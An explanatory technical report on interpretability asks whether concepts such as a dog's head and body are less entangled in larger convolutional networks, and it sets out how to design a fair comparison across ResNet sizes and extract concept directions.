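# Entanglement of visual concepts in convolutional networks of different sizes

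## Concepts, entanglement and network size

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label such as "beagle" or "fire engine". A convolutional network does this by sliding small filters across the picture, then sliding more filters across the results, through anywhere from a few layers to more than a hundred. The layers between the pixels and the label produce long lists of numbers that carry information about concepts a person would recognise, such as fur, wheels or a dog's head. Two concepts are entangled when reading one from these numbers also picks up the other, or when changing one also changes the other. It is not obvious whether concepts should be less entangled in larger networks.

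### From picture to activation vector

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet family, a convenient example because its networks follow one plan at several sizes. The input is a crop of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer applies 64 filters, each of which produces a map of how strongly its pattern appears at each place in the picture. Each map is called a channel (also "neuron", "unit" or "filter" in the literature), and the number of channels in a layer is its width. Four stages of layers follow. Each filter in them takes all the channels of the previous layer as input, so later channels can respond to combinations, such as an eye and a snout in the right arrangement. From one stage to the next, the maps halve in height and width while the number of filters doubles, and the final maps are 7 by 7 grids. The network then averages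 each map to one number, and a last layer turns those averages into scores for 1,000 classes.

An activation vector lists the value of every channel at one of the 49 positions in the final grid. A second version lists each channel's average over the whole grid instead. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026), which compares how networks represent cats, dogs and cars, uses the averaged version. This gives 2,048 numbers per image for ResNet-50 and 1,280 for MobileNetV2, a much smaller network. Averaging is fine for telling dogs from cars, but it is a poor start for telling a dog's head from its body because the average doesn't record where anything was in the picture.

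Even the vector at a single position can be affected by a large area of the input, called its receptive field, which grows with depth. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, show how to calculate the width of this area. Each layer adds (k − 1) times the product of all earlier strides, where k is the width of the layer's filters in pixels and the stride is the step by which a filter moves. The receptive field's width is the sum of these terms plus 1. For ResNet-50 this is 483 pixels, more than twice the width of the input, so a position over the dog's head can in principle be affected by the whole dog.

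In practice, pixels near the centre of the receptive field have far more influence than those at the edges. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) proved for simplified networks that influence falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve. They also measured this in a ResNet they trained to segment street scenes. Its theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, but the part with real influence was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after. A position over the head therefore mostly reflects the head but also some neck and shoulder, so head and body mix a little through geometry alone, regardless of what the channels encode.

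### Concepts and directions

A concept is a visual pattern that recurs across images and that the network's activations register, whether or not people have a word for it. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, uses a narrower definition that covers only notions natural language can describe. The broader definition is needed because networks also register patterns nobody had named. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found channels in the classifier InceptionV1 that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth surface on the other, apparently to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, suspects that most concepts useful for pure prediction are ones humans do not use.

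A concept direction is a vector that represents one concept and has one entry per channel. To detect the concept at some position, we multiply each channel's value there by the matching entry and add up the products (the dot product). A high total means the concept is probably there. A single channel is the special case in which one entry is 1 and all the others are 0.

Early work looked for "detectors", single channels that seem to stand for one concept, either by generating images that activate a channel as strongly as possible or, in the 2017 method Network Dissection, by matching channels to labelled regions of photographs. Schwalbe's review dates the shift from single channels to vectors to 2018, when Net2Vec and TCAV each tied a named concept to a vector across many channels. A year later, ACE found such vectors by clustering, without being given concept names. Olah and colleagues still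 talk mostly about individual channels, including one that responds to dog heads in any pose, but they define a feature as a direction, partly because some channels respond to several unrelated things. They attribute this to superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has channels. Freiesleben reviewed the case for single-channel storage and found it weak, since the supposed detectors often match their concept only loosely and removing them tends to do little damage. One concept can also involve many channels. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) matched the last-layer channels of an ImageNet classifier to labels and found 146 channels for "dog".

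### Three things called entanglement

Papers use the word "entanglement" for at least three different findings. All three can involve the same dog.

A single channel can respond to both a dog's head and its body. A channel that responds to unrelated concepts is polysemantic. The standard example is an InceptionV1 channel that Olah and colleagues found to respond to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A dog's head and body are related, though, so a channel that responds to both may simply represent dogs. Whether that is a defect depends on what one wants to learn from the channel. *Linking in Style* (2024) used an image generator to visualise what individual units in a layer of 2,048 encode. For dog classes, it measured the change separately for parts such as the legs, body, snout, ear and head. Some groups of units kept the parts distinct and others mixed them.

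The directions for "head" and "body" also overlap, meaning that their vectors are not at right angles. The usual measure of overlap is the cosine, cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|), which is 0 at a right angle and 1 when the two directions coincide. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) defines entanglement this way and traces it to concepts that occur together. In photographs of celebrities, beards and neckties tend to appear on the same people, and the fitted directions for "beard" and "necktie" come out similar. Somebody who edits an image by adding the "necktie" direction may therefore add a mustache as well. A second test, closer to the dog example, used synthetic birds, and 70% of those with a given beak were made to have one particular tail. Real heads and bodies must be a worse case, since most photographs that show one show the other.

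The angle between concept directions also depends on how the directions are fitted. Erogullari and colleagues refitted the directions in VGG16 and ResNet18 with a penalty on overlap. The new directions were almost exactly at right angles and still separated images with the concept from images without it almost as well as before. Much of the original overlap therefore came from fitting each concept on its own. The two networks differ in design, so this result is not a comparison of sizes.

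The last finding is a merged concept. A procedure searches the activations for recurring patterns without being given "head" or "body" beforehand, and one of the patterns it returns covers both regions. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) found a version of this in a 2,048-channel layer of Inception V3. They took the 100 images that most strongly activated a channel, grouped them by how close their averaged activation vectors were, and turned each group into a concept direction. One channel, which responded to underwater pictures, gave two concepts at their chosen distance threshold, one for scenes such as coral and one for scuba divers. At a higher threshold, the two groups merged into one concept even though the network was unchanged.

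These findings need not occur together, as an example with two channels shows. Suppose the channels' values over plain background are 2 and 2, and the dog changes them as follows.

| What is at the position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 2 | 2 |
| Head | 3 | 3 |
| Body | 3 | 1 |
| Some of both | 4 | 2 |

Relative to the background, the head adds (1, 1) and the body adds (1, −1). Both raise channel 1 by the same amount, so channel 1 alone is not enough to tell them apart. But the two directions are at right angles, since their dot product is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so using both channels separates the parts completely. In the bottom row, the change is (2, 0). Its dot product with each direction is 2, the same value that a full head or a full body alone gives along its own direction, so the reading is correctly "one of each".

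If the directions of two concepts overlap, both concepts must affect at least one common channel. The dot product of the directions is a sum over channels, so it can only differ from zero if at least one channel has a non-zero entry in both directions.

A merged concept can appear in this sketch too. Suppose an extraction method may return only one direction, the one that captures most of the change from the background across the four rows. It returns (1, 0), which is channel 1 and scores 1 on both the head and the body. The limit of one direction has made the method merge two concepts that the network stores at right angles.

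In the sketch, the body can lower channel 2 only because the background had left that channel above zero. *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, from the widely used network-building library PyTorch, shows that each ResNet block ends in ReLU, a step that replaces negative values with zero. If both concepts could only raise channels, sharing any channel would make the angle between their directions less than 90 degrees. For example, a head of (1, 1) and a body of (1, 0) have a cosine of about 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees. Because activations after ReLU are never negative, the cosine between their raw averages is never negative either, so an analyst who compares these averages without subtracting a baseline will find some overlap nearly everywhere.

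### Width, depth and parameter count

"Larger" also has several meanings. Width is the number of channels in a layer, depth is the number of layers, and the parameter count is the number of values that training adjusts. The parameter counts below come from PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, and the blocks and channels come from He and colleagues. Araujo, Norris and Sim list the receptive fields of the two larger networks. Applying their formula to the published layer sizes gives the other two.

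| Network | Blocks in each stage | Channels in last stage | Parameters (millions) | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 512 | 11.7 | 435 |
| ResNet-34 | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 512 | 21.8 | 899 |
| ResNet-50 | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 2,048 | 25.6 | 483 |
| ResNet-101 | 3, 4, 23, 3 | 2,048 | 44.5 | 1,027 |

Going from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 nearly doubles the parameters and adds 16 layers, but each position in the final grid is still represented by 512 numbers. ResNet-101 also has the same number of final channels as ResNet-50, because all 17 of its extra blocks are in the third stage. If entanglement happens because the last stage has too few channels, neither of these increases in size addresses that cause.

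The step from ResNet-34 to ResNet-50 multiplies the width of the last stage by four while adding only 17% to the parameters, but it changes other things too. Each block in ResNet-34 has two layers of 3 × 3 filters, while each block in ResNet-50 has three layers: 1 × 1 filters that reduce the number of channels, 3 × 3 filters that work on the reduced set, and 1 × 1 filters that expand the result to four times as many channels. With only one 3 × 3 layer per block, the receptive field shrinks from 899 to 483 pixels, so the larger network draws on a smaller area of the picture. If ResNet-50 separated heads from bodies better than ResNet-34, the cause could be the extra channels, the extra layers, the new block or the narrower field. No step in the table changes only the width of the last stage.

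Parameter counts are the least informative of these measures for this purpose. The Wide ResNet-50-2 in PyTorch's collection has 68.9 million parameters, 2.7 times as many as ResNet-50, because it doubles the channels inside each block, but the last stage of both networks outputs 2,048 channels. Parameter counts are even less informative across families. VGG-13, an older and shallower design, has 133 million parameters, three times as many as ResNet-101, but is less accurate.

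### Why the answer matters for inspection

People inspect classifiers to find out whether they work for acceptable reasons. Schwalbe notes that ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, treats manual inspection of algorithms as an important safety measure. She argues that assessing a network requires access to its internal representation in terms people understand. An inspector might want to check that a pedestrian detector registers heads and legs and associates them with people.

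Entanglement makes a network's connections laborious to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a channel with five meanings feeds another channel with five meanings, the single connection between them is effectively 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Entanglement also makes repairs risky, because an engineer who removes a misleading concept may damage a legitimate one whose direction lies close to it.

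If growth alone makes concepts less entangled, inspectors might do best to study the largest model available, even when a small one would be cheaper to run. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) offers a hint of this in language models. It found that the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 had only a weak and noisy form of a mechanism that was clear in the 27-billion-parameter version, and suggested that size probably helps. But it would be rash to assume the same holds for convolutional image networks, because this is one pair of models with a different architecture, tested on text puzzles that the smaller one also solved much less often.

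If concepts do not separate as networks grow, the inspection method has to separate them at every size, so the choice of method matters a great deal. The underwater channel gave one concept or two depending on a distance threshold that the researchers set by hand. Anyone comparing a small network with a large one therefore needs to check that such a setting is not causing the difference.

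## What a larger network should change, and what to hold fixed

The main reason to expect less entanglement in a larger network is that a wider layer has more room for separate concept directions. If a layer with 512 channels has to represent several thousand concepts, some of their directions must overlap, and extra channels would let them overlap less. But this argument applies only to overlap caused by a shortage of channels, and it assumes that the wider network doesn't use its extra channels to represent new concepts.

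### Why overlap can pay

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, storing two concepts in a single number. Each concept is present with probability p, independently of the other. The network could store only the first concept and always mark the second as absent, which is wrong with probability p. Or it could store the first as +1 and the second as −1, and use a step like ReLU, which discards the wrong sign, to read each one. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel to 0 and the network marks both as absent. These two errors occur together with probability p², so the expected number of errors is 2p², which is less than p whenever p is below one half. For concepts that each appear in 5% of images, the expected number of errors per image is 0.005 if they share the number and 0.05 if one is dropped.

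This scheme would suit a fire engine's ladder and a dog's ear, since few photographs show both, but not a dog's head and body, which would cancel every time if they always appeared together.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn such schemes through ordinary training. Each input is a list x of made-up concept strengths (the paper calls concepts "features"). Each strength is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses x to a shorter list, h = Wx, and tries to rebuild x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Column W_i of W is the direction of concept i, and b is a list of learned offsets. Training minimises the squared error, with each concept's error weighted by the concept's importance.

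With five concepts, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network represented the two most important concepts in perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. When the concepts became rarer, the network represented more of them by letting their directions overlap, beginning with the less important ones. The directions for five equally important concepts, each active 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon. Slightly negative offsets help because they push small unwanted signals below zero, where ReLU removes them.

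Unlike ResNet channels after ReLU, the numbers in h can be negative, so *Toy Models of Superposition* also includes a version with ReLU on the middle layer, using ten concepts and five neurons. When each concept was active 5–8% of the time, the best network represented eight concepts with the five neurons, and every neuron was polysemantic. At 4% or less, it represented all ten, each by a pair of neurons (five neurons make exactly ten pairs). Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to occur in real networks but are much less sure that the pentagons and other shapes will.

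### How much room a concept gets

The toy models come with a measure of how far a concept has a dimension to itself. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call it capacity:

C_i = (W_i·W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

The sum runs over all concepts, including i itself. If W_i is at right angles to every other concept's direction, only its own term remains and C_i is 1. Each overlap adds to the denominator and lowers C_i. The capacities of all the concepts in a layer add up to at most the number of dimensions.

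In the pentagon, five directions of length 1 are spaced 72 degrees apart. The dot products of one direction with all five are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. Their squares add up to 2.5, so each concept has a capacity of 1/2.5 = 0.4, and the total is 2, the most that two dimensions allow. In five dimensions, the same concepts can all be at right angles to each other, with a capacity of 1 each and a total of 5.

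Capacity depends on the directions that represent concepts, so it can be high even when single channels mix concepts. In the earlier sketch, where the head added (1, 1) and the body (1, −1), each part has a capacity of 1. If the body adds (1, 0) instead, the head's capacity is 4/5 and the body's is 1/2. The total is 1.3 out of a possible 2, so the two channels could have represented the parts separately, and a shortage of capacity can't explain the overlap. This check is harder to apply to a trained classifier, because a low total may only mean that the analyst has missed most of the concepts.

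For a whole layer, the Welch bound gives the smallest possible worst overlap. However cleverly a network arranges d directions of length 1 in m channels, with d larger than m, at least one pair has a cosine (ignoring its sign) of at least

√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

For 4,000 directions, this is about 0.041 in 512 channels and 0.015 in 2,048. Both are close to a right angle, at 87.6 and 89.1 degrees, but the difference matters because each concept overlaps with thousands of others. When the directions are spread as evenly as possible, the squared overlaps of one concept, including the 1 for itself, add up to m/d, the number of directions divided by the number of channels. Each concept's capacity is the reciprocal, d/m, which is 0.13 in the narrow layer and 0.51 in the wide one.

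The effect on an image depends on how many concepts are present. If ten others are active at full strength and every overlap is at the floor, they can shift the reading of an absent concept by up to 0.41 in 512 channels and 0.15 in 2,048. A reading of 0.41 could be mistaken for a faint dog's head. Training may also leave the overlaps well above the floor. The figure of 4,000 concepts is only an illustration. With 400, every pair could be at right angles in both layers, and the bound would give no reason to expect a difference between them.

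### New channels, new concepts

Scherlis and colleagues derived how the best network of a certain simple kind divides its capacity among concepts. Each concept receives capacity until the reduction in error from adding a little more falls to a threshold common to all concepts. Very important concepts get a full dimension before reaching this threshold, unimportant ones get no capacity, and those in between share dimensions. Sharing only occurs if the concepts' kurtosis, a measure of how much they vary in rare, large bursts, is above 3. The table applies their formula to four concepts with a kurtosis of 9. A concept has this kurtosis if, for example, it is absent in eight of nine inputs and equally likely to be +3 or −3 in the ninth.

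| Importance of concept | Capacity with 2 dimensions | With 3 dimensions | With 4 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.22 | 1 |

With a third dimension, the second concept no longer has to share one. But the network now also represents the fourth concept, which the smaller network did not, and the fourth shares a dimension with the third just as the third did with the second before. Someone who tracked only the second concept would conclude that width reduces entanglement, while an average over all the concepts each network represents would show less improvement. The sharing ends only with the fourth dimension, because there are no more concepts to add.

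In the extreme case, where there were far more concepts than dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the dimensions doubled the number of concepts the network learned, so the room per concept stayed the same. It is hard to say whether ImageNet classifiers are in this situation. They all distinguish the same 1,000 classes, but the number of visual patterns that help with this could be very large. A comparison should therefore follow a fixed set of concepts through all the networks and separately count how many concepts each network represents.

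### Adding neurons without adding parameters

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested whether the number of neurons matters by changing it while holding the number of non-zero weights fixed. They trained a small network, split each neuron into two or four, and divided its incoming connections among the copies so that no two copies shared an input. They then removed the smallest weights to offset the extra outgoing connections, and trained the split network and the original for the same further period.

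The concepts in the first task are known. The input is 32 true-or-false values in eight groups of four, and the correct answer is "yes" if all four values in any group are true. A network with eight neurons reached 78.7% accuracy. Splitting it into 16 neurons raised accuracy to 99.4% when the split kept each group together and to 88.7% when the split was random.

Overlap also fell in runs with eight groups and eight original neurons. Total capacity rose from 3.9 to 7.0 with the informed split and 6.8 with the random one, and the average cosine between neurons' weights fell from 0.29 to 0.15 and 0.17, respectively. Eight neurons have room for eight separate concepts, so the original network left about half of its capacity unused, and much of its overlap was not due to a shortage of neurons.

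Kong and colleagues explain the gain by counting collisions, cases in which one neuron receives all the inputs of two concepts. If each neuron keeps a random fraction 1/α of its inputs and there are α times as many neurons, the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of about α^(2k−1), where k is the number of inputs per concept. With twice as many neurons and four inputs per concept, that factor is 128. The network also needs, for each concept, at least one neuron that still receives all four inputs. Their formula guarantees this with 95% probability for eight concepts only if the original network has at least 41 neurons, far more than the eight in the experiment, so the theory is better at explaining why splitting can help than at predicting these results.

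The image experiments show a similar pattern in accuracy. Some first used CLIP, a large pre-trained model, to turn each image into a fixed list of numbers. Others trained a small convolutional network together with the classifier. The table gives accuracies for random splits.

| Task | Neurons before split | Original (%) | After split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 4 | 78.6 | 83.8 |
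| CIFAR-100, CLIP input | 8 | 57.8 | 65.9 |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP input | 128 | 79.2 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional network | 8 | 14.1 | 47.9 |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional network | 16 | 48.0 | 50.9 |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional network | 128 | 59.7 | 60.0 |

The gains almost vanish by 128 neurons, as one would expect if splitting relieves a shortage of neurons. They also depend on how many classes the network has to represent. With 10 neurons and CLIP input, a random split added 0.8 percentage points on 40 classes and 5.9 points on 100 classes.

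For convolutional networks, this evidence is indirect. Kong and colleagues split only the fully connected classifier, and the convolutional layers before it kept their 64, 128 and 256 channels. On images, they measured accuracy and the angles between neurons' weights but did not check whether recognisable concepts had separated. Adding neurons alone was also not enough. In a control with as many neurons and non-zero weights as the split network, the copies of a neuron could share inputs. This control generally did worse than the split network, and with large splits it did worse than the original network. An ordinary wide ResNet resembles the control in one respect, since its filters share all their inputs.

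### Overlap that width may not remove

Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that chance can produce polysemantic neurons even when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own. The weights are random at the start of training, so one neuron will happen to respond to dogs slightly more than the others do, and training strengthens that response. If the same neuron also happens to respond most to aeroplanes, it can end up representing both while other neurons go unused. This requires something that pushes each concept towards a single neuron, such as a penalty on activations or noise in the neurons.

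The expected number of such accidents can be estimated from the number of concepts, n, and the number of neurons, m. There are about n²/2 pairs of concepts, and each pair starts out on the same neuron with probability 1/m. About half of these collisions survive, because the two concepts must push the neuron in opposite directions. This leaves roughly n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons, an estimate that matched toy networks with 256 concepts and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. For 500 concepts, the formula gives about 122 polysemantic channels out of 512 and 31 out of 2,048. Widening the network therefore helps, but slowly, and it would take more than 62,500 channels to bring the expected number below one.

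The estimate applies best to unrelated concepts. In the toy data only one concept is ever present at a time, so two concepts can share a neuron without harm, and training does not push them apart. A head and a body that appear together would interfere if they shared a neuron. The collisions that survive training also require a neuron that can take negative values, which a channel after ReLU cannot do, so the numbers for a ResNet could be quite different.

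Concepts that occur together raise a different problem. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on pairs of concepts that were always active together but varied independently in strength. With enough room, the networks represented the two concepts as directions at right angles. With less room, they placed the directions side by side, and with less still they merged them, keeping only the sum (a + b)/√2 and dropping the difference (a − b)/√2. If a is "dog's head" and b is "dog's body", the sum is more or less "dog". On this account, a wider network should be able to split "dog" into its parts.

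But a network gains little by using a channel for the difference between two concepts if that difference is small and the classes don't depend on it. If two concepts vary equally and have a correlation of 0.9, their sum carries 95% of the variation and their difference 5%. At a correlation of 1, the difference is always zero, and a network of any width will fail to separate them. In photographs of dogs, the head and body are not perfectly correlated, since some photographs are close-ups of the head, and at a single position in the grid the head is often present without the body. The choice of images and the choice between averaged and single-position activations can therefore matter as much as the number of channels.

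*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that the mixing of two concepts depends on how often they occur together, whether or not they are correlated. Two concepts that each appear independently in 90% of images are uncorrelated but occur together in 81% of them. The result concerns sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers train on another network's activations to extract concepts, so it describes mixing by the extraction tool. It still matters when comparing network sizes, because a tool that merges concepts that often occur together will do so in both the large network and the small one.

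Some overlap may also be useful to the network. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between concepts that share dimensions to save space and concepts that share them because they are related. In its example, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in one plane, while "heads" and "tails" lie on a separate axis. The triangle reflects how the three moves relate, so extra dimensions would not be a reason to separate them. The directions for "dog's head" and "cat's head" might similarly overlap because both are heads, and a network that kept them at right angles would lose that information.

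More broadly, *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) challenges the assumption that better performance implies better-organised representations. Its "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis is that ordinary training tends to produce several disconnected copies of one concept and tie them to things that should be independent. The main evidence is a pair of small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. The first comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing ones they found interesting. For the second, the researchers trained a network with the same layers from random weights to copy the picture.

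The two skulls look identical, but the networks that produce them differ internally. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers, and changing a single weight could alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, nothing was symmetric until the output layer, and changing a single weight distorted the whole skull.

One objection is that the trained network might have tidy concepts along directions that no single neuron reveals. But Kumar and colleagues still found disorder when they looked at the main directions of variation and when they moved the weights in random directions. They also found it in networks that use only ReLU. These checks do not address a stronger objection, that the trained network only had to draw one picture. Such a network gains nothing from storing symmetry once and reusing it, but a classifier trained on thousands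 of images of dogs facing both ways might.

The skull experiment also holds the architecture fixed, so it can't show whether a larger network would entangle concepts less. Kumar and colleagues offer a hint from language models. GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but failed every time with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. The researchers accept that such failures become rarer as models grow, but argue that the internal disorder may persist. If that is true of image classifiers, extra channels could simply hold more copies of "dog's head", each tied to its own pose or background, and measuring accuracy would not reveal this.

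Chris Olah, the first author of *Zoom In*, has tentatively sketched a rough curve of how easy models are to understand as they become more capable. Evan Hubinger described it in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat more capable ones are harder, because they can't represent the right concepts cleanly and use confused ones instead. Models then become clearer again as their concepts sharpen, until at the far end they use concepts that people don't have. Capability depends on data and training as well as size. If the curve is even roughly right, the larger of two networks could be easier or harder to understand, depending on where they fall on the curve, so a study needs at least three or four sizes.

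### Designing a fair comparison

Width and depth should vary one at a time. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained ResNets of varying width and depth. When greater width or depth made a network large relative to its training data, long runs of consecutive layers had nearly the same representation. These runs differed between trained networks, but the layers outside them were often similar across widths and depths. Wide and deep networks with similar overall accuracy also made different errors. The study compared whole layers, not individual concepts, but it gives good reason to treat width and depth as separate variables.

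The theory above is about width, so the most direct test multiplies the channels in every stage by, say, 1, 2 and 4 and keeps the number of blocks fixed. Doubling the channels roughly quadruples the parameters, because the number of weights in a convolutional layer is proportional to its input channels times its output channels. The standard ResNets do not include such a series, so a researcher would have to train one. To test depth alone, a researcher can compare ResNet-18 with ResNet-34, or ResNet-50 with ResNet-101.

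Comparing networks of different depths requires choosing which layers to compare. *Visual Concept Connectome* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) extracted concepts from successive layers and traced the connections between them. In ResNet-50, the regions that concepts covered grew from 4.2% of the image in the first stage to 47.9% in the fourth. On a 224-pixel image, those areas equal squares about 46 and 155 pixels wide. The smaller might hold a dog's eye, and the larger its head and much of its body. Comparing an early layer in one network with a late layer in another would therefore show apparent merging that has nothing to do with network size.

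One way to match layers is by receptive field. The table gives the receptive field's width in pixels at the end of each stage, calculated with the formula of Araujo, Norris and Sim.

| Network | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99 | 211 | 435 |
| ResNet-34 | 179 | 547 | 899 |
| ResNet-50 | 99 | 291 | 483 |
| ResNet-101 | 99 | 835 | 1,027 |

The twelfth block of ResNet-101's third stage has the same receptive field as the final layer of ResNet-50, but it has 1,024 channels instead of 2,048 and is only the 19th of the network's 33 blocks. Matching by relative depth instead pairs the two final layers, but then one receptive field is twice as wide as the other. Neither method is clearly right, so it makes sense to use both and trust a difference only if it appears in both comparisons. Networks that differ only in width (channels per layer) avoid the problem, because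 their corresponding layers have the same receptive field and the same relative depth.

The training recipe also needs to stay the same, since toy models suggest that it can change entanglement by itself. Elhage and colleagues removed superposition by penalizing activations, though this raised the error. They also reduced superposition by training against inputs designed to fool the network. Lecomte and colleagues found that penalties and noise created polysemantic neurons. Shi and colleagues describe toy models in which weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, helped arrange correlated concepts in clusters.

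It is easy to break this rule by accident, because PyTorch's default weights for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 come from different training recipes. For ResNet-50, PyTorch has weights from an older recipe, with about 76% accuracy on ImageNet, and default weights from a newer recipe, with about 81%. For ResNet-18, it has only weights from the older recipe.

Normalisation should also be held fixed. ResNets use batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each channel before ReLU. The shift affects how often a channel outputs zero and how large its output is on plain background, and both affect the angles between concept directions. If the larger networks in a family use a different kind of normalisation, comparing them with the smaller ones can't isolate the effect of size.

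Each size also needs several training runs from different random starts, because chance differences in initialisation are a suspected cause of overlap. If two copies of ResNet-18 differ from each other as much as they differ from a network four times as wide, the comparison has not shown that width matters. Accuracy is harder to control, since a wider network trained in the same way will usually be more accurate. Stopping its training early would equalise accuracy but change the training recipe, so it is better to keep the recipe fixed, report the accuracies, and check whether entanglement varies with accuracy among runs of the same size.

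## Extracting the concepts from each network

After choosing and training the networks, the next step is to find the concepts in each one. The same procedure has to work for every network size, which is hard because most procedures have a setting that can merge or split concepts regardless of what the network does. Some procedures start from examples that people have labelled, while others find recurring patterns in the activations, which are named later.

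### Directions from labelled examples

The simplest method gives a concept activation vector, the kind of direction TCAV uses. To find one for "dog's head", an analyst collects image patches with and without dogs' heads, runs them through the network and records the activation vectors at one layer. A linear classifier then learns a vector w, with one weight per channel, and an offset b, so that w·a + b is positive when the activation vector a comes from a patch with a dog's head and negative otherwise. The vector w is the concept direction.

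This direction depends heavily on which patches without heads serve as negative examples. In the earlier two-channel example, background gave the values (2, 2), a head (3, 3) and a body (3, 1). A classifier that separates heads from background learns the direction (1, 1). One that separates heads from bodies learns (0, 1), which is 45 degrees away, because only channel 2 differs. If the analyst uses bodies as the negative examples for heads and heads as the negative examples for bodies, the two directions are exactly opposite, even though the network stores the parts at right angles. Every network in a comparison therefore needs the same negative examples.

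With 2,000 patches, a linear classifier can fit almost any set of labels perfectly, including random ones, if the layer has 2,048 channels, but it can almost never fit random labels if the layer has 512. Training accuracy would therefore make the wider network seem to represent every concept the analyst thought of, so the analyst has to measure accuracy on patches that the classifier did not see in training. Unrelated directions in a wide layer are also nearly at right angles, so two concepts will look well separated if their directions are badly learned and mostly noise.

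In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) learned each concept's direction from outlines drawn around the concept, so the direction has to locate the concept as well as detect it. They set the top 0.5% of each channel's activations across the probe images to 1 and the rest to 0. They then learned one weight per channel so that the weighted sum of these ones and zeros, passed through a sigmoid to keep it between 0 and 1, matched the outlined regions as closely as possible. The score is the area where the predicted and outlined regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together.

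They applied this to 682 concepts, mainly in AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier. The weighted combination did at least as well as the best single channel for 75.7% of concepts in the last convolutional layer and 91.6% in the first. Most concepts needed only some of a layer's channels. Performance peaked at about 8 channels for object parts, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. For parts, adding more channels then reduced performance, which the researchers attributed to less stable learning with more weights. In a version that only decides whether a concept is somewhere in the image, the combination did worse than a single channel for 133 concepts in the last layer, and 103 of these had 20 or fewer positive examples. Since a layer with 2,048 channels has four times as many weights to learn as one with 512, rare concepts could look worse in the wider network for this reason alone.

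The two versions also differ in which concepts are close together. The nearest directions to "dog" were "cat" and "horse" with outlines, but "muzzle" and "paw" with whole-image labels. An analyst could therefore conclude that the same network mixes up dogs and cats, or dogs and their parts, depending on which version they used.

The layer's resolution also matters. GoogLeNet did worse than VGG16 when Fong and Vedaldi used its final 7 by 7 grid, but better when they used an earlier layer with a 14 by 14 grid, the same size as VGG16's. This is less of a problem within the ResNet family, where the final grids are the same size.

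Labelled methods can find only the concepts somebody thought to label. Kumar (2026), in *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations*, adds that the annotation is costly and subjective. But labels have a large advantage for comparing networks of different sizes, because "dog's head" means the same set of patches in every network. Methods without labels need an extra step to match concepts in the small network to those in the large one.

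### The same network with different probe images

Changing the photographs can change the result, even with the same list of concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) took one ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes and learned concept activation vectors for it separately from two photograph collections, ADE20k and Pascal, using 32 concepts that appear in both. The vectors worked reasonably well within their own collection, but the two vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of only 0.078 and a slightly negative cosine for "rock".

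Ramaswamy and colleagues also labelled 123 single channels with Network Dissection, using each collection in turn, and 60 of them received very different labels. Channel 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. A channel's score for the other collection's concept usually fell below the standard threshold for a match, so most of these channels did not count as matching both concepts.

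They suspect that the collections differ too much in what they contain. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but 0.5% of the ADE20k images. A linear classifier will use anything that helps tell positives from negatives, so if most dogs in one collection are on sofas, part of the "dog" direction may represent sofas instead. They recommend using probe images similar to the network's training data.

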